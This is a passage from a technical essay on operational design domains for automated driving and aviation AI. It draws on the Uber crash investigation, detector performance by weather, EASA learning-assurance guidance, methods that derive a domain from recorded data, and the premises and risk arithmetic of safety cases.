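The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) listed the limits on Uber's test system in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system could run only on routes Uber had already mapped, at up to 45 miles per hour, and not on highways or in heavy rain or snow. Uber set no limit on lighting. Before the collision, the car was travelling at just under 45 miles per hour on a mapped route, on a dry road with street lights, so it was within all the limits. Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, and the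 system reported no faults on this trip. The limits were restrictions on supervised testing, not the declared ODD of a finished product.

The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
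| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, on its path |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's previous positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was crossing the road. It also assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane. According to the NTSB, the design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

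The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to suppress braking for one second in such cases because of concerns about false alarms. It then sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, and the car hit her at about 39 miles per hour. Within Uber's limits on how hard the system could brake and how quickly it could increase braking, the car needed a little over 40 metres to stop from its speed before the slowdown. It was 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before the impact, so it could have stopped if the system had predicted her path by then.

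The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she had been looking at her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. The system was operating within its written conditions but could not handle what happened there. A bad ODD does not fully explain the crash, though, because an operator was supposed to catch the system's errors.

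It supports Ryan and McDermid's argument less well. The unstable classifications fit their account of a component whose perception of the road differs from people's. But discarding the earlier positions, assuming travel along the lane and delaying braking were design choices. "Pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk" is also an ordinary human concept that describes the gap exactly, so someone with a good checklist could have asked about it before the first test drive.

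After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it cannot avoid a collision. These changes enlarge V without changing any condition on roads, speed or weather. Volvo's emergency braking, which was off whenever Uber's system was driving, might also have helped. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors, and its system avoided the collision in 17.

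### Do named conditions predict failures?

The best reply to Ryan and McDermid is that people can only act on a domain they can understand. A regulator can prohibit driving in fog, but not in some region of a space with three million dimensions. Ryan and McDermid accept that someone would have to translate the network's domain back into real-world terms, and the result would be a better human-written domain.

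Developers can also choose the human concepts with the network's task in mind. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) does this for an object detector in an automated valet parking system. It starts from the abilities the system needs, identifies the environmental conditions those abilities depend on, and uses a risk analysis to choose the ODD's attributes.

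Interrogation may have a similar problem if it relies on a second network. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), which derives the domain from recorded data, excludes learned detectors of unfamiliar inputs because they would need their own training, their own safety assurance and another ODD.

We can check how much the named conditions reveal about a detector's performance. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, trained a more recent detector, YOLOv12, on a large set of driving images and sorted its results by weather and time of day. The table gives their results for detecting people.

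| Conditions | Found | Missed | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 23% |

The overall figure hides the poor result in fog, but anyone who sorts the images by weather and time of day will find it. This counts against Ryan and McDermid, because these ordinary human categories do expose a weakness of the network.

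The sample in fog is only 22 people, so Herd and colleagues attach an uncertainty to each estimate. With r people found and s missed, their method gives

estimate = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2).

For fog at dawn or dusk, the estimate is 6/24 = 0.25 and the uncertainty is about 0.08, compared with 0.0005 for clear daytime. The images include only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. A simple count would give a detection rate of 0%, but Herd and colleagues estimate 1/3 with an uncertainty of 2/3, so an engineer would need more data before concluding anything. They suggest that results like these can justify excluding a condition from the ODD or testing it more.

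However, the detector missed 87 times as many people in clear daytime as in fog at dawn or dusk, and the share it missed in clear daytime was no lower than its overall average. Restricting the ODD to clear days would have excluded the fog, but the detector would still have missed more than a third of the people. These results are for single images, and some of those people may have been far away or partly hidden. A car takes many images of the same person and may also have radar or lidar, so it would miss far fewer. Still, "clear" and "daytime" do not distinguish the people the detector finds from those it misses.

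Ryan and McDermid are therefore right that describing weather and light is not enough to establish where a network works. But that is no reason for developers to spend less effort on the description, because distance and partial concealment are human concepts too, and a finer breakdown might explain many of the remaining misses. Interrogation seems most valuable for whatever that breakdown leaves unexplained, such as the mural.

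### The training distribution

People also confuse the ODD with the training distribution, the statistical pattern of the data developers used to train a learned component. The ODD is a set of conditions, whereas a distribution also describes how often each condition occurs. Developers normally use the ODD to decide what data to collect, but the training distribution can still differ from it in several ways.

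A rare condition may be inside both the operational design domain (ODD) and the training data. If a maker permits driving in fog and at night, a truck on a foggy night is inside the ODD. It may also be in the training data, but perhaps in only a few of many thousands of images.

A condition may also be common on the road, and inside the ODD, but missing from the data. Suppose a developer collects all its images between May and September, and declares an ODD of dry roads in daylight at temperatures down to −10 °C. On a January morning, most pedestrians are wearing thick coats and hoods, but none of the network's training images show people dressed that way. Conversely, the data may include conditions that the ODD excludes. The images Herd and colleagues used include snow, and a company could train on all of them and still prohibit driving in snow.

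Even if the data include every condition in the ODD, the proportions may be wrong. Suppose a share w of the pedestrians a car encounters appear in fog at dawn or dusk, and the rest in clear daylight. With Herd and colleagues' estimates, the detector would find

0.65 × (1 − w) + 0.25 × w

of them. If w is 1%, the result is about 65%. In a foggy fishing port where w is 30%, it is 53%. The software and the ODD are the same in both places.

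Finally, the network may perform badly even in a condition that is inside the ODD and common in the data. Clear daytime is probably an example for Herd and colleagues' detector. An out-of-distribution detector, which flags inputs unlike the training data, would be unlikely to flag clear daytime images.

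## Domains for a single learned component, and domains drawn from data

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out how it ties a learned component's data to its written domain in a March 2024 concept paper. The paper covers machine learning that assists people such as pilots and air traffic controllers or shares decisions with them. It applies only to models that stay fixed after approval.

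### One domain for the system, another for the component

EASA defines the operational domain as the conditions under which a whole product or AI-based system "is specifically designed to function as intended". This is nearly the same as SAE International's definition of an ODD. A snowstorm that a car can't drive in would be part of the car's operational domain under Shakeri's definition but not under EASA's.

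EASA reserves the term ODD for what it calls the AI/ML constituent, the part of the system built around a machine-learning model. This ODD refines the system's operational domain in the detail developers need to select data. It also guides data collection and preparation, and later the monitoring of data in service. EASA considers a correct and complete ODD a prerequisite for good data sets. Aviation engineers already record operating conditions, but not formally enough for AI, according to EASA. EASA also allows the range of one parameter in an ODD to depend on the value of another.

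Aviation safety analysts don't usually assign a failure probability to software. They rely on a disciplined development process to remove errors. Errors in a learned model can come from its data as well as its code, so EASA adds "learning assurance", a set of planned activities to find and correct errors in the learning process and to show that the model works on inputs it was not trained on.

### A camera that finds the runway

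One of EASA's use cases is a visual landing guidance system. The table below describes an invented system of this kind, in which a neural network finds the runway in images from a forward-facing camera. All the figures are illustrative.

| Condition | Whole system | Learned component | Data to collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glide angle | 3° approach | 2.0° to 4.5° | five bands of half a degree |
| Distance to the runway | 3,000 m down to 300 m | runway 18 to 355 pixels wide | images all the way down |
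| Light | daytime | 1,000 to 100,000 lux, sun at least 10° from the centre of view | overcast, high sun, low sun behind, low sun to one side |
| Runway type | paved, 30 to 60 m wide | asphalt or concrete, in three width classes | ten runways of each of the six types |

The component's range of glide angles is wider than the system's because gusts push aircraft off the intended path, and the network still has to find the runway when that happens. The distance row changes units, because the network receives an image and not a distance. If the camera has 2,048 pixels across a 60-degree view, a runway W metres wide appears about

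1,774 × W / d

pixels wide from d metres away. A 30-metre runway is therefore 18 pixels wide at 3,000 metres, and a 60-metre runway is 355 pixels wide at 300 metres. A different lens would change these numbers without changing anything in the system's operational domain. The component may also need rows that the system-level description lacks, such as how far the camera tilts when the aircraft pitches or rolls.

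The plan requires 5 × 4 × 60 = 1,200 approaches. At 70 metres per second, each takes about 39 seconds, so a camera that takes ten images a second would collect about 460,000 images. These images would show only 60 runways, so the network may learn the surroundings of those runways instead of what runways have in common. The developer should therefore reserve some runways only for testing.

The table also omits the runway's surroundings. *Comprehensive Multi-Environment Operational Design Domain Taxonomy for Intelligent Systems Safety Design* (Al-Shareefy, Butler and Hoang, 2024) includes landscape types such as desert, coast, forest and arctic in a taxonomy for land and air systems. If all 60 runways are in northern France, the plan will produce no images of runways surrounded by sand, although the written ODD doesn't exclude them.

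### Complete data and representative data

EASA expects a test data set to cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". Roughly, data are complete if they include every part of the ODD, and representative if they have the same mixture of conditions as real operation. These aims can conflict. Suppose the sun is low and to one side on 2% of real landings. A representative set of 1,200 approaches would include 24 with the sun in that position, too few to cover each of the 30 combinations of glide angle and runway type even once. The plan above collects 300, so it's more complete but less representative. A developer may need one set to look for weak spots and another to estimate how often the system will fail in service.

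EASA suggests dividing the parameter space into small boxes and checking the data in each, but doesn't set the necessary level. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) complain in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that developers also get no further guidance on defining the two domains, and propose a tabular language for doing so.

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, turned completeness into a count. They used VerticalCAS, a system under development that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They describe its ODD with five variables: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until the aircraft are closest, and the previous advice. Dividing these into 100, 32, 32, 60 and 9 bins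 gives

100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 combinations.

Stefani and colleagues then dropped the previous advice, which doesn't describe the positions of the aircraft, and the other aircraft's vertical speed, because it flies level in their scenarios. That left 192,000 combinations. They also removed cases in which the aircraft could not come dangerously close in time. At its maximum vertical speed of 3,200 feet per minute, an aircraft covers 53 feet per second, so with τ seconds left only altitude differences up to

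h(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3 × τ) feet

could shrink to the danger threshold of 100 feet. Ten seconds before the closest point, for example, the limit is 633 feet. Finally, they removed cases in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically.

This left 76,416 combinations. The 1.97 million recorded states in their database covered 2,001 of them, or 2.6%. Nobody had designed the recorded scenarios to cover the ODD, so the low figure isn't surprising. The method also lists the empty combinations for developers to test next.

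Stefani and colleagues say that their reductions discard no safety-relevant combination. That would be a strong claim for the full ODD, which allows the other aircraft to climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute. Tests could fill all 76,416 combinations without including a case in which the other aircraft climbs or descends. Removing aircraft that are moving apart also assumes that the network gives them sensible advice. If a pilot were safely descending below another aircraft and the network advised a climb, it could create the conflict it was meant to prevent. Stefani and colleagues do stress that a single data point fills a combination, which shows that someone ran a test there but not that the system behaved correctly.

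### The state of the rules in late 2026

The March 2024 concept paper is guidance, and EASA describes it as neither definitive nor detailed. EASA is developing the binding version through a rulemaking task, which starts from the requirements of the EU's AI Act, according to its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. EASA's (2026) list of its recent AI work for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities includes the first proposal but no second one.

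The agency also released a proposed third issue of the concept paper on 3 June 2026. According to EASA (2026), it adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation in which a human may be remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August.

Developers are also waiting for an industry standard from a joint working group of SAE International and EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards. In March 2024, EASA said the standard was still in preparation and planned to draw on it when completing its own compliance guidance. EASA's September 2026 account doesn't mention the standard, so it may still be unpublished.

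### Drawing the domain around recorded data

Some dependencies between conditions, especially those involving weather, are too complex for experts to write down in advance, so an alternative is to start with the data. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) proposed describing ODDs in aviation through data, in contrast to the scenarios used for cars. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, which four researchers at the German Aerospace Center published in January 2026 and later revised, goes further and uses a seven-step method to compute the domain's boundary from recorded conditions.

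1. Sort the records into those that belong in the domain and those that explicitly don't. Set aside some of the records that belong, to calibrate the boundary at the end.
2. Merge records that differ by less than the recording equipment can resolve, so that an aircraft that stays in one state for an hour doesn't count thousands of times. The remaining records are called anchor points.
3. Place a bell-shaped function on each anchor point. It equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance.
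4. Set the width of each bell from the spacing of the anchors. Bells are wide where anchors are close together and narrow around isolated ones.
5. Combine the bells into a single score between 0 and 1 for any set of conditions.
6. Check the score at every record that doesn't belong. If it is too high, shrink the bell that contributes most, and repeat until all these scores are below a chosen limit.
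7. Choose the threshold above which conditions count as inside the domain, so that only a chosen share of the records set aside in the first step fall below it.

For conditions x with n parameters, the bell at anchor i is

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ × Σₖ (xₖ − xᵢₖ)² / σᵢₖ),

where σᵢₖ is the squared width of the bell along parameter k. Leaving out a tiny lower limit that keeps the computation stable, the width comes from

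σᵢₖ = (s × m)² × exp(−dᵢₖ / m).

Here m is the median distance from an anchor to its nearest neighbour, dᵢₖ is the distance from anchor i to its own nearest neighbour along parameter k, and s is the square root of the natural logarithm of the number of anchors. The combined score is

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)).

For example, if two bells give 0.6 and 0.5 at some point and the others give 0, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The result doesn't depend on the order of the data, and anyone who repeats the calculation gets the same domain, which is useful for certification.

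The method requires someone to label each record correctly as inside or outside the domain, so some judgement about the domain comes before the data. The parameters must be continuous or numerical and have comparable scales. Each bell treats its parameters as locally independent. The final calibration assumes that future conditions will resemble the records set aside. The researchers have not tested what happens if operating conditions differ from those in development, or if some labels are wrong.

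### How well it recovered a known domain

The researchers first tested the method on artificial domains whose true boundaries they knew. They compared it with the convex hull, the shape a tight rubber band would make around the data points. The table gives the overlap between each estimate and the true domain as a share of the total area the two cover together, so 1 is a perfect match.

| True domain | Bell-shaped functions | Convex hull |
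|---|---|---|
| Two separate blobs | 0.855 | 0.488 |
| Banana | 0.775 | 0.338 |
| Ring | 0.892 | 0.898 |

The hull did slightly better on the ring, although it fills in the hole. The bells extended a little beyond the true edges all round, which wrongly included about as much area as filling the hole did. Established statistical methods for outlining data are harder to beat than the hull. On the two-dimensional tests, the new method came within about 0.015 of the best of them on a scale from 0 to 1, but did not beat it.

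Results were worse with more parameters. In a test with five parameters and sparse data, the overlap was at most 0.029 with the standard width rule and a fixed threshold of 0.5, while a narrower width reached 0.591. The final calibration step is there partly to address this, but real ODDs usually have more than five parameters.

The researchers then tested the method on two collision-avoidance systems. One advises on vertical manoeuvres and had 622,110 anchor points, and the other advises on horizontal manoeuvres and had 385,925. They generated a million test points for each system and compared the computed domain with the known ODD. At least 99% of the points the method accepted were inside the known ODD, whatever the threshold. But with the threshold set to exclude 10% of the records set aside, the method accepted only 59% of the test points inside the known ODD for the vertical system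 and 46% for the horizontal one.

The first result is less impressive than it looks, since a region drawn tightly around points inside the ODD will mostly stay inside it. The second shows that the 10% limit applies only to how often the method wrongly rejects conditions like those already recorded, and the recordings had missed large parts of the ODD. Half of the test points were small displacements of recorded states, so the method would probably accept a smaller share of points spread evenly across the ODD.

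### Correlated parameters

A domain that gives each parameter an independent range forms a box, which describes correlated parameters badly. Suppose the landing system's developer records the aircraft's distance and height on approaches at angles between 2.5° and 3.5°, from 3,000 metres to 300 metres. The heights run from 13 to 183 metres. If the domain is written as these two ranges, it includes an aircraft 183 metres up and only 300 metres from the runway, which would have to descend at 31° to reach it. Only about 17% of the box lies between the 2.5° and 3.5° approach paths.

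As a result, a tester who samples the box evenly will run five out of six tests on approaches that nobody flies, and a monitor that checks each range separately will accept an aircraft that is far too high. The convex hull and the data-derived method would both exclude the 31° descent, as would a better choice of parameters. If the developer specifies the glide angle instead of the height, two independent ranges describe the domain exactly, and a pilot can still read them. Stefani and colleagues did something similar for VerticalCAS by deriving an altitude limit from the physics instead of the data. Fitting a shape to data seems most useful when nobody knows the formula.

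### A gap in the middle

Suppose the landing developer has images every 10 metres of distance, except between 1,500 and 1,000 metres, where the recordings were lost. The range "300 to 3,000 metres" and a convex hull both include the gap, but the data-derived method excludes it. With 222 anchor points spaced 10 metres apart, each bell is about 14 metres wide, so the score at 1,250 metres is practically zero and the domain splits in two.

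In a similar test, the researchers removed a region from the vertical collision-avoidance data. The convex hull wrongly accepted 55% of new points from that region. The data-derived method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% when given the region's records as examples of what to exclude.

Excluding such a gap is not always right, however. The landing network would probably work at 1,250 metres, because runways differ in width and the images include every apparent width from 18 to 355 pixels despite the gap in distance. For example, a 60-metre runway at 1,500 metres appears 71 pixels wide, and a 30-metre runway at 1,000 metres appears 53 pixels wide. Now suppose the developer extends the system to night landings, and has images in full daylight and in darkness with the runway lights on, but none at dusk. The network may well fail at dusk, when faint markings appear together with bright lights, a combination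 that neither set of images shows. In both cases, the developer would have to test the network in the missing conditions to find out whether the gap matters.

### Evidence is not performance

A domain drawn around data shows where evidence exists, which differs from where the system works, where people will use it, and what the maker intended. The researchers acknowledge that the computed domain includes unsafe conditions if they were recorded and leaves out safe conditions if they were not. Uber's test cars had often driven the route in Tempe, so a domain drawn around those drives would very likely have included the road where the crash happened.

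The computed domain also doesn't show how common each condition is. The researchers count the records they merge, but the count doesn't affect the bells. The records set aside keep their original frequencies and so influence the threshold, but each condition is still only inside or outside the domain, whether it occurs on most landings or on one in a thousand.

The method also weakens a certification check. EASA wants test data to cover the ODD so that missing data show up as a gap. If the developer draws the ODD around the data, the data cover it almost automatically, and the check no longer reveals gaps. It works only if the developer compares the computed domain with something defined independently of the data, such as the operational domain that EASA requires for the whole system. In the landing example, that comparison would show that the system is meant for paved runways anywhere, but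 the evidence comes from northern France.

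## The domain as a premise in a safety case

A developer who has defined a domain and collected data for it still has to persuade regulators and others that the vehicle is safe enough to use. Developers usually do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (ISO/TS 5083, 2025) defines the safety case for a Level 3 or Level 4 vehicle as a claim about one feature "in a given environment". The ODD describes that environment and is therefore a premise of the argument, so an error in it can undermine the conclusion even if the vehicle passed every test.

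The argument has four premises:

1. The written domain adequately describes the conditions the system is meant for.
2. The system is acceptably safe in those conditions.
3. The system stays in those conditions, or leaves them without unreasonable risk.
4. The first three premises remain true as the roads and the software change.

If all four are true, the system is acceptably safe in service. Safety engineers often draw such arguments as a tree, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it and evidence such as test reports at the bottom.

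Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2025), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, say that the car industry tends to write the safety argument at the end of development. They warn that the argument then gets built around whatever evidence the developer already has, and they want developers to start it with the first design concept and revise it as the design changes. An ODD written at the end could have the same fault, because the developer may list only the conditions that the tests happened to cover.

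### Describing the domain adequately

The main objection to the first premise is that nobody can fully describe an open road in advance. The University of York warns in its guidance that if an ODD omits an important condition, the developer may never consider it during safety assurance, which could lead to unforeseen hazards. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020) explains that the boundaries of the ODD determine which objects and events the system has to deal with, so they are a source of requirements for all its parts. If the domain doesn't mention large animals, the developer may therefore set no requirement to detect deer, collect no images of them and run no tests with them.

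*Setting AI in context* (2022) adds that SAE International's definition leaves a lot of room for interpretation about how to argue that an ODD is complete. UL 4600, the American standards organisation UL's standard for evaluating autonomous products, gives developers some help with this. UL (2023) published the third edition in March 2023, and the American National Standards Institute's online shop still listed it as the most recent in June 2026.

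Each clause of UL 4600 states a requirement and then lists "prompt elements", which are topics for the safety case to address. UL classifies them as mandatory, required, highly recommended, recommended or pitfalls, according to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024). Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* quoted Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit, as saying, "You can't pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it." The developer has to consider every item and argue that the risk is acceptable despite it, but doesn't have to build a vehicle that can handle everything on the lists.

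UL also treats unstructured environments as in scope unless the safety case specifically disclaims them. One of its examples is the first vehicle to enter a farm field used as an overflow car park, with no lane markings or attendants and with cows and hay bales scattered around. If a robotaxi company never thinks about fields, its safety case has a gap that an assessor can find. With the opposite default, the company would have excluded fields without considering whether its cars might end up in one.

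ASAM's permissive mode has the same default. That default is risky in a car's software but much safer in a safety case, because an assessor can send the document back before anyone sells the car.

UL calls its lists non-exhaustive and expects design teams to add to them, so they are only a partial reply to the objection. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) argues that traceable definitions of the ODD and of the vehicle's behaviour make the developer's assumptions about an open environment explicit. An explicit assumption can still be wrong, but an outsider can challenge it, and the developer can check it against the conditions the fleet later encounters. "Adequately" in the first premise should probably mean only that the domain includes every condition the developer has reason to think affects safety, and that the developer has a way to discover the others before they cause much harm.

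### Safe enough inside the domain

The second premise needs a standard of acceptable safety. ISO suggests that a developer could derive one from traffic statistics, such as the number of kilometres driven per accident. UL excludes from its scope the question of how much risk society should accept. Koopman (2024) calls a system acceptable if a safety case shows that it meets every constraint in a comprehensive set of safety constraints. An assessor can check this, but establishing that the set is comprehensive raises the same problem of completeness as the first premise.

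Testing alone can hardly establish the second premise. Suppose the acceptable rate is one serious failure in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. To be 95% confident that a system meets this, a developer would have to drive it for about

3 / 10⁻⁷ = 30 million hours

without a serious failure. That would take 1,000 vehicles more than three years of driving day and night, and a software change in the meantime would cast doubt on the hours already driven. In its announcement of the third edition, UL (2023) points out that UL 4600 sets no minimum number of test miles. The developer instead has to argue that its mixture of analysis, simulation, closed-course testing and road testing is good enough, for the first vehicle and again for each software update.

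The developer also has to look for conditions inside the domain that expose weaknesses in the system. This is the subject of ISO 21448, which ISO (2022) published for hazards that arise when nothing has broken. A separate series, ISO 26262, covers faults in electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 has two central concepts:

- A functional insufficiency is a weakness in the specification or in the system's technical ability. For example, the specification may leave out an uncommon road sign, or a sensor may have too short a range.
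- A triggering condition is a specific condition of a driving scenario that activates the weakness. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is whatever led to the mistake.

For the traffic-jam feature that mistakes shiny cracks for lane lines, the insufficiency is the software's inability to tell the two apart, and the triggering condition is light rain on the cracks. This condition is inside the written domain but outside the validity envelope. ISO 21448 states that "designed" in the definition of the ODD means "specified", which makes such failures easy to describe.

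Developers can only test triggering conditions they know about. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* describes the reasoning behind ISO's approach, which requires evidence that the system behaves safely in known scenarios and that unknown, unsafe ones are sufficiently unlikely. For the second part, a developer can estimate how often new triggering conditions still appear. Suppose engineers have found 12 triggering conditions in 10,000 hours of driving, and four of them occurred only once. The Good–Turing method, a standard statistical estimate, divides the number seen once by the hours driven, which gives 4 / 10,000, or a new triggering condition about every 2,500 hours. At that rate, the developer isn't ready to claim that few remain. The estimate assumes that later driving resembles the testing, so it would be unreliable in a new city.

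The word "safe" in the second premise can also hide an average. Suppose the failure rate is 10⁻⁸ per hour almost all the time, but 10⁻⁴ when the sun is low over a wet road, which is the case for one hour in a thousand. The average is

0.999 × 10⁻⁸ + 0.001 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁷,

which is close to the target. But over 90% of the risk comes from 0.1% of the hours, and in those hours the system is a thousand times worse than the target. A developer who knows this can exclude low sun over wet roads from the domain, and the average in the remaining conditions falls to 10⁻⁸. The risk then depends on whether the car can recognise those conditions and stop driving in them.

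### Staying inside, or leaving safely

A developer can make the second premise easier to defend by excluding every difficult condition from the ODD, but those conditions still occur on the road. To address this, UL requires the developer to argue that the exclusion doesn't itself result in unacceptable risk.

UL gives two examples. In the first, the ODD excludes unpaved roads without lane markings, and the developer argues in the safety case that the company's maps and geofence (a virtual boundary) will keep vehicles off them. But a paved road also loses its markings during resurfacing, while traffic still uses it, so the developer also has to argue that the company will quickly identify those roads. In the second, the ODD excludes snow, but the safety case still has to cover unforecast snow that starts during a trip. The developer argues that the vehicle can stop safely in its lane despite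 the snow, and that snow is so rare in the area that occasional stops in a lane add an acceptable risk. This argument might work in Phoenix but fail in Minneapolis with the same vehicle and ODD.

Loba and colleagues use the response to an ODD exit as the worked example for their method of developing and maintaining a safety argument. The example suits the method because the response depends on the monitor that detects the exit, the manoeuvre that follows and the road where the vehicle stops, and any of these may change after release.

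For a Level 3 feature, the third premise also depends on the driver. UL 4600 assumes driving without human supervision, and UL excludes the question of whether ten seconds is enough warning for a driver to take over. Evidence that drivers take over in time would therefore have to come from elsewhere. ISO/TS 5083 does cover Level 3. ISO 21448 covers Levels 1 to 5 and includes reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver switching a feature on outside the ODD described in the manual. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) considers ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 insufficient for Levels 3 to 5 and recommends using UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 together to close the gap.

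### How much risk undetected exits add

The second and third premises both leave some risk, and a simple sum shows how the two parts compare. Let h_in be the rate of serious failures per hour inside the domain, h_out the rate when the vehicle is outside the domain without having detected it, and q the share of its hours that it spends in that state. Then

total rate = (1 − q) × h_in + q × h_out.

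All the numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose h_in is 10⁻⁷, h_out is 10⁻³ and q is 10⁻⁴. The total is

0.9999 × 10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁷.

The vehicle is outside its domain for only one hour in 10,000, or about a third of a second per hour of driving, but that time contributes as much risk as all its other driving. The result changes quickly with q.

| Share of hours outside, undetected (q) | Risk from inside | Risk from outside | Total per hour |
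|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.01 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 × 10⁻⁷ | 11 × 10⁻⁷ |

If q is 1 in 1,000, making the vehicle ten times safer inside its domain reduces the total by only about 8%, while reducing q to 1 in 10,000 would cut the total by more than 80%.

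The value of q is roughly the number of exits per hour, times the share that go undetected, times the average duration of an undetected exit in hours. For example, if the system exits the domain once every 100 hours, the monitor misses 10% of exits, and an undetected exit lasts six minutes (0.1 hours) on average, q is about 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴. The developer could reduce q with better route planning, which would reduce the number of exits, or with a better monitor, which would reduce the other two factors.

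The sum leaves out exits that the vehicle does detect. In this example, it detects 0.009 exits per hour and stops each time. If one stop in 100,000 leads to a serious crash, for instance because someone drives into the back of the car, that adds 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ serious crashes per hour, almost as much as h_in. UL's snow example is about this risk.

The hardest number to estimate is h_out. *Setting AI in context* states that nobody can guarantee any level of safety outside the ODD. Developers rarely test there, so they have little data. Some exits from the ODD are harmless, such as driving at 61 kilometres per hour when the limit is 60, but others may be much worse than average. A cautious developer would therefore assume a high h_out and concentrate on reducing q.

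The value of q also depends on how the ODD is defined. ISO 21448 includes the system's own state, such as its computing and sensing capabilities, among the ODD's conditions, whereas SAE International treats a failed sensor as a system failure, not an exit from the ODD. If a camera slowly gets dirty and nothing detects it, a company that follows ISO 21448 could count the hours of operation with the dirty camera in q, while one that follows SAE could count them in h_in. The total would be the same, but their values of q would not be comparable.

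### The same text on a changed road

A safety case that is sound when the developer signs it may be wrong a year later, even if nobody has edited the ODD. One cause is concept drift, a change over time in P(Y | X), the distribution of correct outputs Y for a given input X. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from feature drift, a change in P(X), the distribution of the inputs themselves.

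Suppose a new narrow, three-wheeled electric delivery van becomes popular, and the law classes it as a motorcycle. The motorway feature's ODD allows motorcycles, so it also allows the vans, with no change to its wording. But the feature's learned controller was trained only on two-wheeled motorcycles, and it uses their lean to predict lane changes. The vans change lanes without leaning. If the controller mispredicts one lane change in 1,000 for ordinary motorcycles and one in 20 for the vans, and vans make up 5% of the class, the overall error rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.35%.

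If the vans look unusual to the camera, comparing the inputs with the training data may reveal the change. If they look like ordinary motorcycles from behind, the inputs seem familiar and only the correct prediction has changed. Leest and colleagues consider concept drift difficult to detect because the change is in something the system doesn't observe. The correct answer is often available only later, if at all, but a car gets some answers quickly because it can compare where it expected a vehicle to go with where the vehicle went a second later.

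Rule changes have a similar effect. A highway authority might open the hard shoulder to traffic at rush hour. The road looks the same on camera, but a vehicle approaching on the shoulder is now ordinary traffic. The change also affects the third premise, because the shoulder is where the car was supposed to stop after leaving its domain.

A change to the software can also invalidate the safety case, in the same way as concept drift. Leest and colleagues' definition of concept drift doesn't cover such a change, because the correct answers stay the same. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer retrains a pedestrian detector on more night-time images and will accept at most ten misses per 1,000 pedestrians in any condition.

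| Conditions | Share of pedestrians | Misses per 1,000, old model | Misses per 1,000, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, daytime | 70% | 2 | 1 |
| Dry, night | 20% | 9 | 4 |
| Light rain | 10% | 5 | 12 |
| All | 100% | 3.7 | 2.7 |

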